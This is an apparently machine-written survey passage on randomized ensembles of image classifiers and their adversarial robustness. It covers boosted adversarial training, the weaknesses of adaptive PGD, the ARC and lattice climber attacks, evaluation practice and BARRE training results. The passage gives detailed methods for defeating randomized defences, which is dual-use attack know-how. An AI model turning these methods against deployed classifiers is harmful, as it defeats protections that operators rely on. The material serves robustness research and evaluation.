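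The theorem fails with three labels, even if the defender may use any classifier. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explain this with an example from earlier work on optimal transport. Three equally likely points, x₁, x₂ and x₃, have labels 1, 2 and 3. The attacker can move each point anywhere within a perturbation ball around it. Every two balls overlap, but no position lies in all three. This happens, for example, when the points are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9 and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. The midpoint of each side is 0.95 from the corners at its ends, while the centre of the triangle is about 1.1 from all three corners.

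A deterministic classifier gives each position one label. Where the balls around x₁ and x₂ overlap, it cannot output both 1 and 2, so the attacker can fool it on at least one of the two points. The same holds for the other two pairs, so the classifier can be robust at no more than one of the three points, and its risk is at least 2/3.

Now take two members that give the correct label wherever only one ball reaches, and settle the overlaps in opposite cyclic orders:

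| Overlap between the balls of | Answer of f₁ | Answer of f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 2 | 3 |
| x₃ and x₁ | 3 | 1 |

Each member mislabels every point in one of that point's two overlaps. For instance, the attacker can fool f₁ by moving x₁ towards x₃. Both members therefore have a risk of 1. But whichever overlap the attacker moves a point into, exactly one member still labels it correctly, so the equal mixture has a risk of 1/2, which is lower than any deterministic classifier can achieve.

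No classifier, deterministic or randomized, can have accuracy above 1/2 under attack, because the attacker can move each point to one of its two overlaps with equal probability. Each overlap then receives two labels in equal amounts, so any answer there is right at most half the time.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues build the same mixture from stronger members. They use six classifiers, one for each priority order of the labels, and each classifier assigns every overlap to the label with the higher priority. Each is robust at the point whose label comes first and has a risk of 2/3, the best possible for a deterministic classifier. Drawing from all six with equal probability again gives a risk of 1/2. By the risk identity of the previous section, the expected matching-pennies gap is 1/6.

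The proof for two labels does not extend to more labels, because a threshold may no longer select exactly one. With two labels, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so every threshold defines a complete classifier. In the overlap between x₁ and x₂, the mixture gives labels 1 and 2 a probability of one half each. If the threshold is below one half, both labels pass it, and otherwise neither does. The defender needs a separate rule for such ties, and any rule lets the attacker cause errors on at least two of the three points.

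### Robust classification as a packing problem

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, extend the analysis to more labels when the data consist of separate points. They treat finding the lowest adversarial risk as a set-packing problem, which means selecting as much as possible without choosing things that conflict. They identify three structural conditions on the support of the data (where points occur, regardless of their probabilities) that are necessary for randomization to improve robustness. They also construct several distributions where randomizing significantly lowers the optimal risk.

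In this setting, two points conflict if they have different labels and their perturbation balls overlap. A deterministic classifier can be robust at every point in a group exactly when no two of them conflict, since it can then assign each point's label to its whole ball. It minimizes its risk by being robust at the conflict-free group with the highest total probability.

A randomized classifier can give the same position different labels, each with some probability. Let qᵢ be the probability that it classifies point i correctly under the worst perturbation. If several points with different labels can reach the same position, their qᵢ sum to at most one, because the classifier outputs only one label each time it runs. The defender maximizes the average qᵢ under these limits. This is a fractional packing problem, which *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with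 a Test-time Attacker* (2023) also uses. In the triangle, at most two points can reach any position, so every qᵢ can be one half. A deterministic classifier can classify only one of the three points correctly under the worst perturbation.

Standard results on packing problems show when the two versions have the same optimum. They always do with two labels, because the points then fall into two groups and conflicts occur only between the groups. This agrees with the threshold-vote theorem. With more labels, a difference requires at least one of these arrangements:

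- a group of three or more mutually conflicting points that can't all reach the same position;
- an odd ring of five or more points, each in conflict only with its two neighbours in the ring;
- the reverse of such a ring, where each point conflicts with all the others except its two neighbours.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the perturbation balls are boxes with parallel sides, and if every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point. The triangle example therefore can't occur under the ℓ∞ budgets used in most image experiments, but a ring can. With a budget of 1, the points (0, 0), (1.9, 0), (2.5, 1.9), (1, 3) and (−0.5, 1.9) form a ring of five. Their labels are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3, and they are equally likely. Any three of them include two with overlapping boxes and different labels, so a deterministic classifier can be robust on at most two, and its lowest possible risk is 3/5. Choosing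 at random between two members that assign the overlaps in opposite directions around the ring lowers the risk to 1/2.

When perturbations are limited in ℓ2 norm, the gain from randomizing can grow with the number of labels. For example, ten equally likely points, each with a different label, can all be 1.9 apart in nine or more dimensions. With a budget of 1, an attacker can move any two of them to the same position, but no position is within reach of three. A deterministic classifier can therefore be robust at only one point, so its risk is at least 0.9. If f₁ assigns each overlap to the lower label and f₂ assigns it to the higher, each has a risk of 0.9, but choosing between them with equal probability gives a risk of 0.5.

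The difference is smaller when each point has few conflicts. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* builds a conflict-free group by drawing a sequence of points at random and keeping each point that appears before all those it conflicts with. If every point has an equal chance at each draw, a point with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1). Some group is at least as large as the average one, so if all points are equally likely and none has more than d conflicts, a deterministic classifier can reach a robust accuracy of at least 1/(d + 1), which is one half when each point has at most one conflict.

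These examples don't show how common such arrangements are among real images. If images with different labels were always more than 2ε apart, no balls would overlap and some deterministic classifier would have zero risk. The high risk of trained networks would then come from the limits of the networks and their training. Random selection could still help, for the same reason that it helps linear classifiers, but only because nobody had found the better deterministic classifier.

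### Why adding scores carries no guarantee

The threshold-vote theorem says that a good deterministic combination exists for two labels. It does not say that adding the members' scores is one. Dbouk and Shanbhag construct an example in which the sum is less robust than either member. Both points have label 1, and each member answers 1 when its score is at least zero:

| | Score of f₁ = u₁ + u₂ | Score of f₂ = u₁ − u₂ | Sum = 2u₁ |
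|---|---|---|---|
| Point (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Point (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Each member classifies one point correctly, and robustly if the ℓ2 budget is below about 0.71, but misclassifies the other with high confidence. If the first point has probability p, the members have risks of 1 − p and p, while their sum has a risk of 1. The sum misclassifies both points even without an attack, because at each point the wrong member's score is three times as large as the right one's.

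Adding easier inputs gives the earlier case, where two members fail on different 30% shares of the data. Here, 30% of inputs are at each of the two points and the other 40% are at (5, 0), also with label 1. Both members are robust at (5, 0), so the sum has a risk of 60% and the random draw 30%. A vote that outputs 1 if either member does is robust on all the data.

The sum's risk can't exceed 60% here. When every member gives the correct label its highest score, the sum does too, so an attacker has to fool at least one member to fool the sum. The sum's risk is therefore at most the members' risks added together, η₁ + η₂ + … + η_M. For five members with a risk of 20% each, this limit is 100%, while the risk of a random draw among them can't exceed 20%.

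Converting the scores to probabilities before adding them limits how much one member can contribute, but a wrong member can still outweigh a correct one. With two labels, if one member gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is 0.305, so the combined answer is wrong.

Combining the members' answers instead of their scores does provide a guarantee, though a looser one than the random draw has. Each member votes for its answer with a weight equal to its sampling probability, and the label with the most weight wins. If the correct label loses, the members that answered wrongly must have a total weight of at least one half, so the same perturbation would make the randomized ensemble err at least half the time. The vote's risk is therefore at most twice that of the random draw, for any number of labels. For example, if the random draw has a risk of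 20%, the vote has a risk of at most 40%. Once the draw's risk reaches 50%, the bound is at least 100% and therefore uninformative, as it is for the five ResNet-20 networks described earlier, which had a measured risk of 54.2%.

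## How attacks on the average loss overstated robustness

Choosing good members and sampling probabilities requires an attack that finds the worst perturbation. For neural networks, researchers first used PGD on the members' average loss. This made randomized ensembles look much more robust than they were, until two groups published stronger attacks in 2022.

### Boosted adversarial training

The authors of *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* based a training method on their theorem that some mixture beats any given classifier. They call it boosted adversarial training, and it builds an ensemble of two members:

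1. Train f₁ by adversarial training.
2. Perturb every training image so as to fool f₁, and store the results.
3. Train f₂ in the normal way on the stored images, without making any perturbations against f₂ itself.

In the theorem, f₂ is the best reply to the attack on f₁, so a perturbation that fools f₁ should fail against f₂. Pinot and colleagues searched a grid of sampling probabilities and reported results for an ensemble that draws f₁ 80% of the time. For larger ensembles, they suggest training each new member on perturbations made against all the earlier members together.

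The tests used wide networks (WideResNet-28-10) and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 42% for a single adversarially trained network and 55% for the ensemble. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 26% and 40%. The ensemble's clean accuracy was two or three points lower than the single network's.

The 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 partly reflects the choice of baseline. It compares an ensemble with 55% accuracy under attack to a network with 42%. A supplementary table shows that this ensemble was built on a different version of f₁, which already had 46%. Pinot and colleagues had picked that version because it did best under attack. When they started from the 42% network instead, the ensemble reached 52%. The two ensembles gained 9 and 10 points over their own first members.

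### Averaging scores or averaging losses

An attacker who knows the sampling probabilities can average over the members exactly, but has to decide what to average. One option is to average the scores, which are often called logits, and compute the loss of the result:

L( Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢ(x + δ), y )

The other is to compute each member's loss and average those:

Σᵢ αᵢ L( fᵢ(x + δ), y )

Running PGD on the average of the losses is called adaptive PGD. (Dbouk and Shanbhag shorten this to APGD, which elsewhere stands for Auto-PGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack.)

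Earlier work on randomized defences had recommended averaging the scores, and Pinot and colleagues repeat this advice in a footnote. Their supplement adds that it suits noise injection better than mixtures. A network with added noise gives scores in a similar range on every run, but two separately trained members may give scores in very different ranges, so the member with the larger scores can dominate the average. Because averaging the losses produced better perturbations for some images, Pinot and colleagues ran both versions of the attack and kept whichever perturbation caused the higher expected error.

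They also followed a published list of checks for attacks on new defences. Increasing the steps from 100 to 200 made no difference, the loss had settled by the end of each run, and accuracy fell to zero as the budget grew. The attack passed these checks but still missed many perturbations that would have worked. The checks test whether PGD is maximizing its loss properly, but not whether a higher average loss means that more members are wrong.

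Perdomo and Singer had warned in 2019 that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

### What adaptive PGD maximizes

Dbouk and Shanbhag analysed adaptive PGD for linear members with two labels, +1 and −1. Each member has a score fᵢ(x) = wᵢ · x + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of weights. The gradient of the expected cross-entropy loss is then

g = −y · Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ

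where λᵢ is the probability that member i currently gives to the wrong label. The same gradient direction would come from attacking a single linear classifier with the weights Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ wᵢ. Every step of adaptive PGD is therefore a step of ordinary PGD against this averaged classifier, which changes as the λᵢ change. The averaged classifier may not be a member of the ensemble, so a perturbation that moves towards its boundary need not cross the boundary of any real member.

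In the earlier example with two linear members, the average loss is 0.60 for the diagonal perturbation, which fools neither member, and 0.54 for the perturbation that fools one of them. Even an attack that maximizes the average loss perfectly will therefore choose the perturbation that fools neither. Multiplying both members' scores by ten changes none of their answers, but the average loss becomes 0.14 for the diagonal perturbation and 0.66 for the other, so the same attack now fools one member. Whether adaptive PGD works can thus depend on the scale of the scores, even though that scale has no effect on the ensemble's robustness.

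The factors λᵢ worsen the problem, because λᵢ is close to one for a member that is confidently wrong and close to zero for one that is still confidently right. Suppose the current perturbation already fools f₁, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.05, but not f₂, which gives it 0.8. With equal sampling probabilities and weights of similar size, f₁ then contributes nearly five times as much to the gradient as f₂ (0.95 against 0.2), so the attack's next step is directed mainly at the member it has already fooled.

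Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that adaptive PGD is not consistent in the sense defined earlier. A simple version of their counterexample has one-dimensional inputs and the members

f₁ = u + 1

f₂ = −u + 1

The input u is 0, its label is +1 and the attack budget is 2. Moving u to −2 fools f₁, and moving it to 2 fools f₂. At 0, the gradients of the two classifiers' losses are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average loss, and a gradient attack that starts there never moves.

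A random start is enough to avoid this failure, because the average loss rises in both directions away from 0. An attack that starts slightly to one side will continue to the edge of the budget and fool one member. A random start doesn't help in the diagonal example, where the highest average loss is in the wrong place.

More searching can even make adaptive PGD weaker. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested this on an ensemble of two ResNet-20 networks that they had trained on CIFAR-10 by boosted adversarial training:

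| Version of adaptive PGD | Accuracy left, ℓ∞ | Accuracy left, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.10% | 69.21% |
| With a random start | 62.80% | 69.28% |
| With ten random restarts | 62.95% | 70.14% |

An attack with restarts keeps the perturbation with the highest average loss, which may fool fewer members than one it discards. If it instead kept the one with the highest expected error, adding a candidate could never weaken the attack.

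### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag propose a different attack, called ARC (for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), which deals with the members one at a time. For linear members with two labels, it works as follows:

1. Sort the members by sampling probability, highest first, and start with no perturbation.
2. For the next member, compute the distance from x to its boundary and the direction of the shortest path across it.
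3. Add a step in that direction to the current perturbation, then rescale the total to length ε.
4. Run all members on the result. Keep the new perturbation if the expected accuracy has not risen, and otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every member has had its turn.

If a member's boundary is less than ε away, ARC makes the step long enough to fool that member regardless of the earlier steps. The closer this distance is to ε, the longer the step has to be, and the less of the earlier perturbation remains after rescaling.

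ARC is provably consistent for these members. If some allowed perturbation fools a member, that member's boundary must lie within the budget. If ARC reaches this member without having fooled any other, its next candidate perturbation will fool the member. The expected accuracy then drops below one, so ARC keeps the candidate. It stays below one because ARC rejects any later step that raises it.

Consistency guarantees only that ARC fools at least one member, so ARC can still miss the worst perturbation. In the earlier example with sampling probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the attacker can fool either f₁ alone or f₂ and f₃ together. ARC starts with f₁ and lowers the expected accuracy to 0.6. If a step towards f₂ would fool only f₂, the accuracy would rise to 0.7, so ARC rejects the step. The same can happen with f₃. ARC then ends with an error rate of 40%, although fooling f₂ and f₃ together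 would have given 60%.

Some loss of this kind may be hard to avoid in large ensembles, given Perdomo and Singer's NP-hardness result for linear members with two labels.

For neural networks, ARC replaces each member with a linear approximation around the current point. For each member, it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other label and takes a step of limited length towards the nearest one. After going through all the members, it starts again from the new point, running 20 rounds on small images and 50 on ImageNet. Searching for the nearest boundary is slow when there are many labels, so for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet Dbouk and Shanbhag checked only a small fixed number of labels. On CIFAR-100, checking four made the attack more than 14 times faster without making it less effective. The consistency proof doesn't extend to networks, because a linear approximation may put the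 boundary in the wrong place.

### What ARC found

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained two-member ensembles by boosted adversarial training on four datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They chose the sampling probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under adaptive PGD, which on CIFAR-10 meant drawing f₁ about 90% of the time. The table gives their ℓ∞ results, using ResNet-18 and a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, and ResNet-20 and a budget of 8/255 for the others.

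| Dataset | f₁ alone, PGD | f₁ alone, ARC | Ensemble, adaptive PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 42.36% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 18.36% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| SVHN | 53.55% | 49.01% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 21.03% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under adaptive PGD, the ensemble seems to improve on f₁ by 11 to 15 points. Under ARC, the improvement disappears on every dataset except SVHN, and a calculation below shows that the SVHN figure is too high. It also disappears with four other network designs on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble's accuracy under ARC is 3 to 6 points below that of f₁ under PGD.

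Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the ensembles are more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network. Their main comparison exaggerates the gap because it tests the ensemble with ARC and the single network with PGD, a slightly weaker attack. Using ARC on both shrinks the gap from 5 points to 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 4.8 points to 1.5 on ImageNet.

The sampling probabilities don't explain the result either. Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of drawing f₁ and found that accuracy under ARC was highest when the system always used f₁. In the same test they tried other attacks, including PGD on the averaged scores, PGD on a randomly chosen member and versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. ARC was the strongest at every setting, by about 20 points when the system drew f₁ between 50 and 90% of the time. Averaging scores instead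 of losses made little or no difference.

When the system drew f₁ at least 80% of the time, attacking f₁ alone worked better than adaptive PGD. On CIFAR-10, PGD on f₁ left that member correct on 45.66% of images. Even if f₂ then classified every image correctly, an ensemble that drew f₁ 90% of the time would have an accuracy of 0.9 · 45.66 + 0.1 · 100 = 51.1%, ten points below its 61.10% accuracy under adaptive PGD.

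### Members that resist each other's perturbations

An ensemble whose members resist each other's perturbations can mislead an evaluator even more. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three published ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE, a method for training deterministic ensembles whose members have different weaknesses, and chose among them with equal probability. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations made against either of the others, but essentially 0% accurate on perturbations made against itself.

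Adaptive PGD reduced this ensemble's accuracy to 43.36% at 8/255, close to that of a single adversarially trained ResNet-20. ARC reduced it to 14.88%, which means that its perturbations fooled 2.55 of the three networks on average. Attacks on one member rarely fooled another, but perturbations that fooled several members at once were common. Ensembles trained with TRS and ADP, two other methods for increasing diversity, also looked more robust under adaptive PGD than under ARC, though only slightly so for ADP.

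Dbouk and Shanbhag note that some training methods could benefit from the flaw in adaptive PGD, even if they weren't designed to. Methods that make the members' gradients point in different directions also make those gradients cancel in the average, which weakens the attack whether or not the members become harder to fool.

The two attacks give much closer results when every member is robust on its own. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained eight ResNet-20 networks separately by adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget, each with a robust accuracy of about 62%. ARC was still slightly stronger, but under both attacks robust accuracy rose with the number of members, with a gain of under 3 points for all eight. They recommend this simple ensemble as a baseline for any new training method.

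### A ceiling that follows from the members' own accuracies

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the claim for CIFAR-10 without any new attack. PGD reduced the accuracy of f₂ to zero, so the attacker can fool it on every image. By the lower bound given earlier, a two-member ensemble with such a member has a risk of at least

min(η₁, ½)

whatever the sampling probabilities. PGD shows that η₁ is at least 54.34%, so the ensemble's risk is at least 50% and its robust accuracy at most 50%. A robust accuracy of 61.10% was impossible.

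Knowing the sampling probabilities gives a tighter limit. Suppose the system draws f₁ with probability α, which is at least one half. On images where the attacker can fool f₁, it does so, and the ensemble is right at most 1 − α of the time. On the others it fools f₂, and the ensemble is right α of the time. Therefore

robust accuracy ≤ α(1 − η₁) + (1 − α)η₁

With α = 0.9, the upper limit is 46.5% using the PGD figure for f₁ and 43.9% using ARC's lower figure of 42.36%. The ensemble's accuracy also can't fall below α(1 − η₁), because f₁ is right on the images where the attacker can't fool it. If 42.36% is the true robust accuracy of f₁, the ensemble's must lie between 38.1% and 43.9%. ARC's figure for the ensemble, 40.71%, is within that range.

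The same formula casts doubt on the 55% robust accuracy that Pinot and colleagues originally reported. They drew f₁ 80% of the time and measured its accuracy under attack as 46%. If their f₂ was as easy to fool as the ones that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained, the ensemble's robust accuracy was at most 47.6%.

The check also shows that ARC can miss perturbations. On SVHN, ARC reduced accuracy to 49.01% for f₁ alone and to zero for f₂ alone, so the ensemble's robust accuracy cannot exceed 50% under any sampling probabilities. Yet ARC measured 52.01% for the ensemble. Combining the perturbations it found against f₁ and f₂ separately would have given a lower figure than its attack on the whole ensemble did.

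The limit is useful only when at least one member is weak and the ensemble is small. For the three DVERGE networks, each with a risk of about 1, it allows a robust accuracy of up to 66.7%. The reported 43.36% is well below that limit, so only a stronger attack could show that it was too high.

### Averaging probabilities

A second group broke boosted adversarial training independently in the same year. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, the paper that introduced the MRBoost method mentioned earlier, trained a two-member ensemble of nine-layer networks on CIFAR-10. They kept PGD but averaged the members' probabilities instead of their scores:

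maximize −log( α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ )

where pᵢ is the probability that member i gives to the correct label at x + δ.

| Test of the ensemble | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 79.08% |
| PGD on the averaged scores | 60.72% |
| Perturbations made against f₁ alone | 54.60% |
| PGD on the averaged probabilities | 37.37% |

A single adversarially trained network of the same design was 45.08% accurate under twenty-step PGD. As in the other replication, attacking f₁ alone lowered accuracy more than attacking the averaged scores, which was meant to account for both members.

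Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original attack treating the ensemble as if it added its members' scores, when it actually picks one member's label. The gradients may be a further reason. For linear members with two labels, member i contributes to the gradient of the new loss in proportion to αᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), compared with αᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for adaptive PGD. The extra factor pᵢ shrinks as a member gives less probability to the correct label. In the earlier case, where f₁ gives the correct label probability 0.05 and f₂ gives it 0.8, f₂ now contributes more than three times as much as f₁, so the attack focuses on the member it hasn't yet fooled.

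Averaging probabilities doesn't make PGD consistent. In the example with two linear members, the new loss is still highest on the diagonal, where both members classify correctly. The gradient from members that are very confident and correct also stays weak, because it still contains the factor 1 − pᵢ, which is close to zero for those members. Gradients this small can be lost to rounding, which is also why PGD failed against some single networks.

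The two papers' results can't show which of the new attacks is stronger, because the networks and sampling probabilities differed. But both papers conclude, using different methods, that a two-member ensemble trained this way is no more robust than a single adversarially trained network.

### The lattice climber attack

Later work has looked for attacks with stronger guarantees. In *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023), Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre analysed the geometry of the problem and defined two properties that an attack on a mixture should have, effectiveness and maximality. They showed that no existing attack had both, and proposed a new attack. The final version, *Lattice Climber Attack* (2025), appeared at ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference.

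The lattice climber attack's name fits a natural way to organize the search. The sets of members that a perturbation might fool form a lattice ordered by inclusion, from the empty set up to the whole ensemble. With three members there are eight sets, and an attack can climb from fooling f₁ to fooling f₁ and f₂, and then all three. Like ARC, the attack has theoretical guarantees only for linear members with two labels. For neural networks, a low error rate under this attack can't prove that an ensemble is robust.

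### What an evaluation has to report

An evaluation of a randomized ensemble should begin with the sampling probabilities and each member's robust accuracy under a strong attack such as AutoAttack. These figures set an upper limit on the ensemble's robust accuracy, so any higher result means the attack on the ensemble failed. They also show whether the ensemble improves on its best member, which matters to an operator who could use that member alone.

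The evaluator should attack the ensemble in several ways and score each perturbation by its exact expected error, which takes one run of each member. The attacks should include one against each member alone, one designed for sets of members, such as ARC, PGD on the averaged losses, and PGD on the averaged probabilities. The evaluator should then count only the most damaging perturbation for each image. Suppose one attack causes an expected error of 90% on half the images and 10% on the rest, and another does the reverse. Each attack alone gives an average error of 50%, but taking the worse of the two for each image gives 90%.

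If the ensemble has few members, the evaluator can also attack every possible group of them. Four members form 15 groups, so this takes 15 attacks per image. Ten members form 1,023 groups, so the evaluator has to attack only a selection. Each attack should drop a member from its loss once that member is wrong, so that it can focus on the rest.

Standard checks are still worth doing, although passing them proves little. More steps or restarts should never raise the measured accuracy, and a large enough perturbation budget should bring it to zero. Repeating the attacks with all scores multiplied by several constants is an easy test for the dependence on scale described above. If the measured accuracy changes a lot, at least one version of the attack is failing to find perturbations that work.

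Single networks used for comparison need to be tested with attacks as strong as those used on the randomized ensemble. Otherwise, a difference between the PGD and ARC attacks can look like a difference between the classifiers, as happened with about 3 of the 5 points in the CIFAR-10 comparison. The report should also give clean accuracy for both classifiers.

The best sampling probabilities also depend on the attack used to tune them. When Dbouk and Shanbhag followed the original method and tuned them under adaptive PGD, robust accuracy was highest with f₂ drawn about one time in ten, but under ARC it was highest with f₂ never drawn. Evaluators should therefore tune the probabilities with the strongest available attack, on images kept separate from the test set, and report how robust accuracy changes as the probabilities vary.

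## Training members for random selection, and robustness per unit of compute

With two equally likely members, a randomized ensemble has an adversarial risk of ½(η₁ + η₂ − s), where η₁ and η₂ are the members' own adversarial risks and s is the share of inputs at which the attacker can fool each member separately but not both with the same perturbation. Training can lower the ensemble's risk by making the members more robust or by raising s. These aims tend to conflict, because a network that learns to resist perturbations that fool the other member has less capacity left to resist those that fool it. If the first member's risk is unchanged and the second loses one percentage point of robust accuracy, the ensemble's risk still falls as long as s rises by more than one point.

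Boosted adversarial training made its members' weaknesses too different. Its second member resisted perturbations made against the first but had no robustness of its own. Two copies of the same network would have the opposite problem, since every perturbation that fooled one would fool the other and s would be zero. A good training method has to produce members of similar robustness that no single perturbation fools together.

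### Three ways to train the members

The simplest method is independent adversarial training, which repeats ordinary adversarial training M times from different random starting weights. Each member ends up about as robust as a single network, but any differences in the members' weaknesses arise by chance. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) gives a reason to expect only modest differences. In its tests, perturbations made against one model still fooled a copy trained from a different random seed, though less often. Attackers who trained several copies and made perturbations against all of them did nearly as well as by attacking the target directly.

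Zhang and colleagues designed MRBoost for deterministic ensembles. Like other boosting methods, it adds members one at a time and trains each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The theory behind it concerns the margin of a vote, which is the share of votes for the correct label minus the share for the most popular wrong label. If four of five equally weighted members label a photograph of a cat "cat" and one labels it "dog", the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The aim is to maximize the smallest margin over all training images and allowed perturbations.

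Zhang and colleagues prove a necessary and sufficient condition for an ensemble with the largest possible margin to classify every training image correctly under attack. For any weighting of the combinations of image, wrong label and perturbation, at least one available classifier must choose the correct label more often than the wrong one, by some fixed amount. They also prove that no other boosting method can guarantee the same result under a weaker condition.

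With two labels, an ensemble with large margins would also suit random selection. A margin of 0.6 means that members with 80% of the weight answer correctly, so a member drawn with those weights is right 80% of the time. But the version of MRBoost for neural networks replaces the votes with summed scores, which have a useful gradient, and a large margin in summed scores doesn't ensure that most members are right. If the correct label leads by 3 in one member and trails by 1 in each of two others, the summed scores favor the correct label, but a member drawn at random is right only a third of the time.

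In practice, each new MRBoost member starts from the previous member's weights and trains on inputs perturbed against the summed scores of all the members so far, including itself. Its loss adds a term to cross-entropy that pushes down the scores of wrong labels. Dbouk and Shanbhag used this loss for every network in their comparison of training methods, so the loss can't explain the differences they found.

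Their own method, BARRE (Boosting Algorithm for Robust Randomized Ensembles), follows nearly the same sequence as MRBoost. The main difference is that BARRE makes its perturbations against a random draw from the members instead of their sum.

### The BARRE training loop

BARRE builds an ensemble as follows:

1. Train f₁ by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Copy the weights of the latest member into a new one, fₘ, and give all m members equal sampling probabilities.
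3. For each batch of images, attack the randomized ensemble, including fₘ, under the current sampling probabilities.
4. Adjust the weights of fₘ alone to lower its loss on the perturbed images.
5. After every ten passes through the training images, compute the best sampling probabilities again.
6. After 100 passes, freeze fₘ and return to step 2, until there are M members.

At the start of step 3, fₘ has the same weaknesses as the member it came from. Training then makes it less vulnerable to the perturbations that currently damage the ensemble most. It also has to keep some robustness of its own, because the attack targets fₘ too.

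Step 5 checks the short lists of candidates when there are two or three members, and runs ten rounds of OSP, the subgradient search, when there are more. Each round attacks every training image once, so for a fourth or fifth member the search makes as many attacks as the training itself. This adds considerably to the computation estimated earlier, but the search can drop a member that doesn't help. If the attack always found the worst perturbation, the ensemble's risk on the training images would never exceed that of f₁ alone.

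The attack in step 3 is PGD on the members' averaged probabilities, even though ARC is a stronger attack for measuring robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag tried both when training the second of two ResNet-20 networks. With ARC, the ensemble was more accurate on unaltered images and more robust on the training images, but much less robust on the test images. They suggest that ARC's training perturbations don't generalize well to new images.

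### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Dbouk and Shanbhag compared the three methods under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All ensembles for a given network and dataset share the same f₁, which is also the single network. The ResNet-20 and MobileNetV1 ensembles have five members, and the ResNet-18 ensembles have four. Every ensemble, including those trained with MRBoost, draws one member per query. The table gives robust accuracy under ARC.

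| Dataset and network | Single network | Independent training | MRBoost, sampled | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.04% | 21.11% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV1 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 25.95% | 27.53% |
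| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 25.65% | 26.93% |

BARRE has the highest figure in every row, but most of the improvement over a single network comes from independent training alone. On CIFAR-10, independent training accounts for 71% of BARRE's gain with ResNet-20, 91% with MobileNetV1 and 79% with ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, its share ranges from 56% to 93%.

BARRE's lead over independent training ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Dbouk and Shanbhag give one result per ensemble, without repeated training runs, so leads of 0.2 or 0.3 points may be due to chance. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights varied in robust accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points, though averaging over several members should reduce this variation.

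The larger benefit may be higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-20 ensemble trained with BARRE classified 76.28% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 73.90% for the independently trained ensemble. With ResNet-18, the figures were 83.54% and 80.99%. The gain comes from the later BARRE members. From the first ResNet-20 member to the fifth, clean accuracy rises from 73.18% to 77.60%, while robust accuracy falls from 41.99% to 37.01%. This is probably because the training perturbations target the whole ensemble, so they damage the new member less than perturbations designed for it alone.

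The risk identity shows what BARRE gains and loses in robustness. With equal sampling, the difference between the ensemble's robust accuracy and its members' average is an estimate of the expected matching-pennies gap:

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Training | Members' average | Ensemble | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Independent | 42.08% | 45.77% | 3.69 points |
| ResNet-20 | BARRE | 39.82% | 47.35% | 7.53 points |
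| MobileNetV1 | Independent | 46.38% | 49.57% | 3.19 points |
| MobileNetV1 | BARRE | 42.28% | 49.91% | 7.63 points |
| ResNet-18 | Independent | 48.62% | 51.43% | 2.81 points |
| ResNet-18 | BARRE | 46.04% | 52.13% | 6.09 points |

BARRE at least doubles the gap for all three networks, so it gives the members more distinct weaknesses. But the members also become less robust, which cancels most of the benefit. With MobileNetV1, the gap grows by 4.4 points and the members' average robustness falls by 4.1.

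Even so, the ensembles are far from the theoretical limit. The independently trained ResNet-20 ensemble had a risk of 54.2%, against a lower bound of 11.6%. Ordinary errors account for 14.5 points of this gap, because the ensemble misclassifies 26.1% of unaltered images and its adversarial risk can't be lower than that. This leaves at most 28 points for perturbations that fool several members together. BARRE's ensemble still had a risk of 52.7%.

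### One member's compute against four

The next table compares BARRE with deterministic MRBoost on CIFAR-10. BARRE runs one member per query, and MRBoost runs all of them.

| Network | MRBoost, 2 members | BARRE, 2 members | MRBoost, 3 members | BARRE, 3 members | MRBoost, 4 members | BARRE, 4 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 44.68% | 44.38% | 46.09% | 45.41% | 46.34% | 46.44% |
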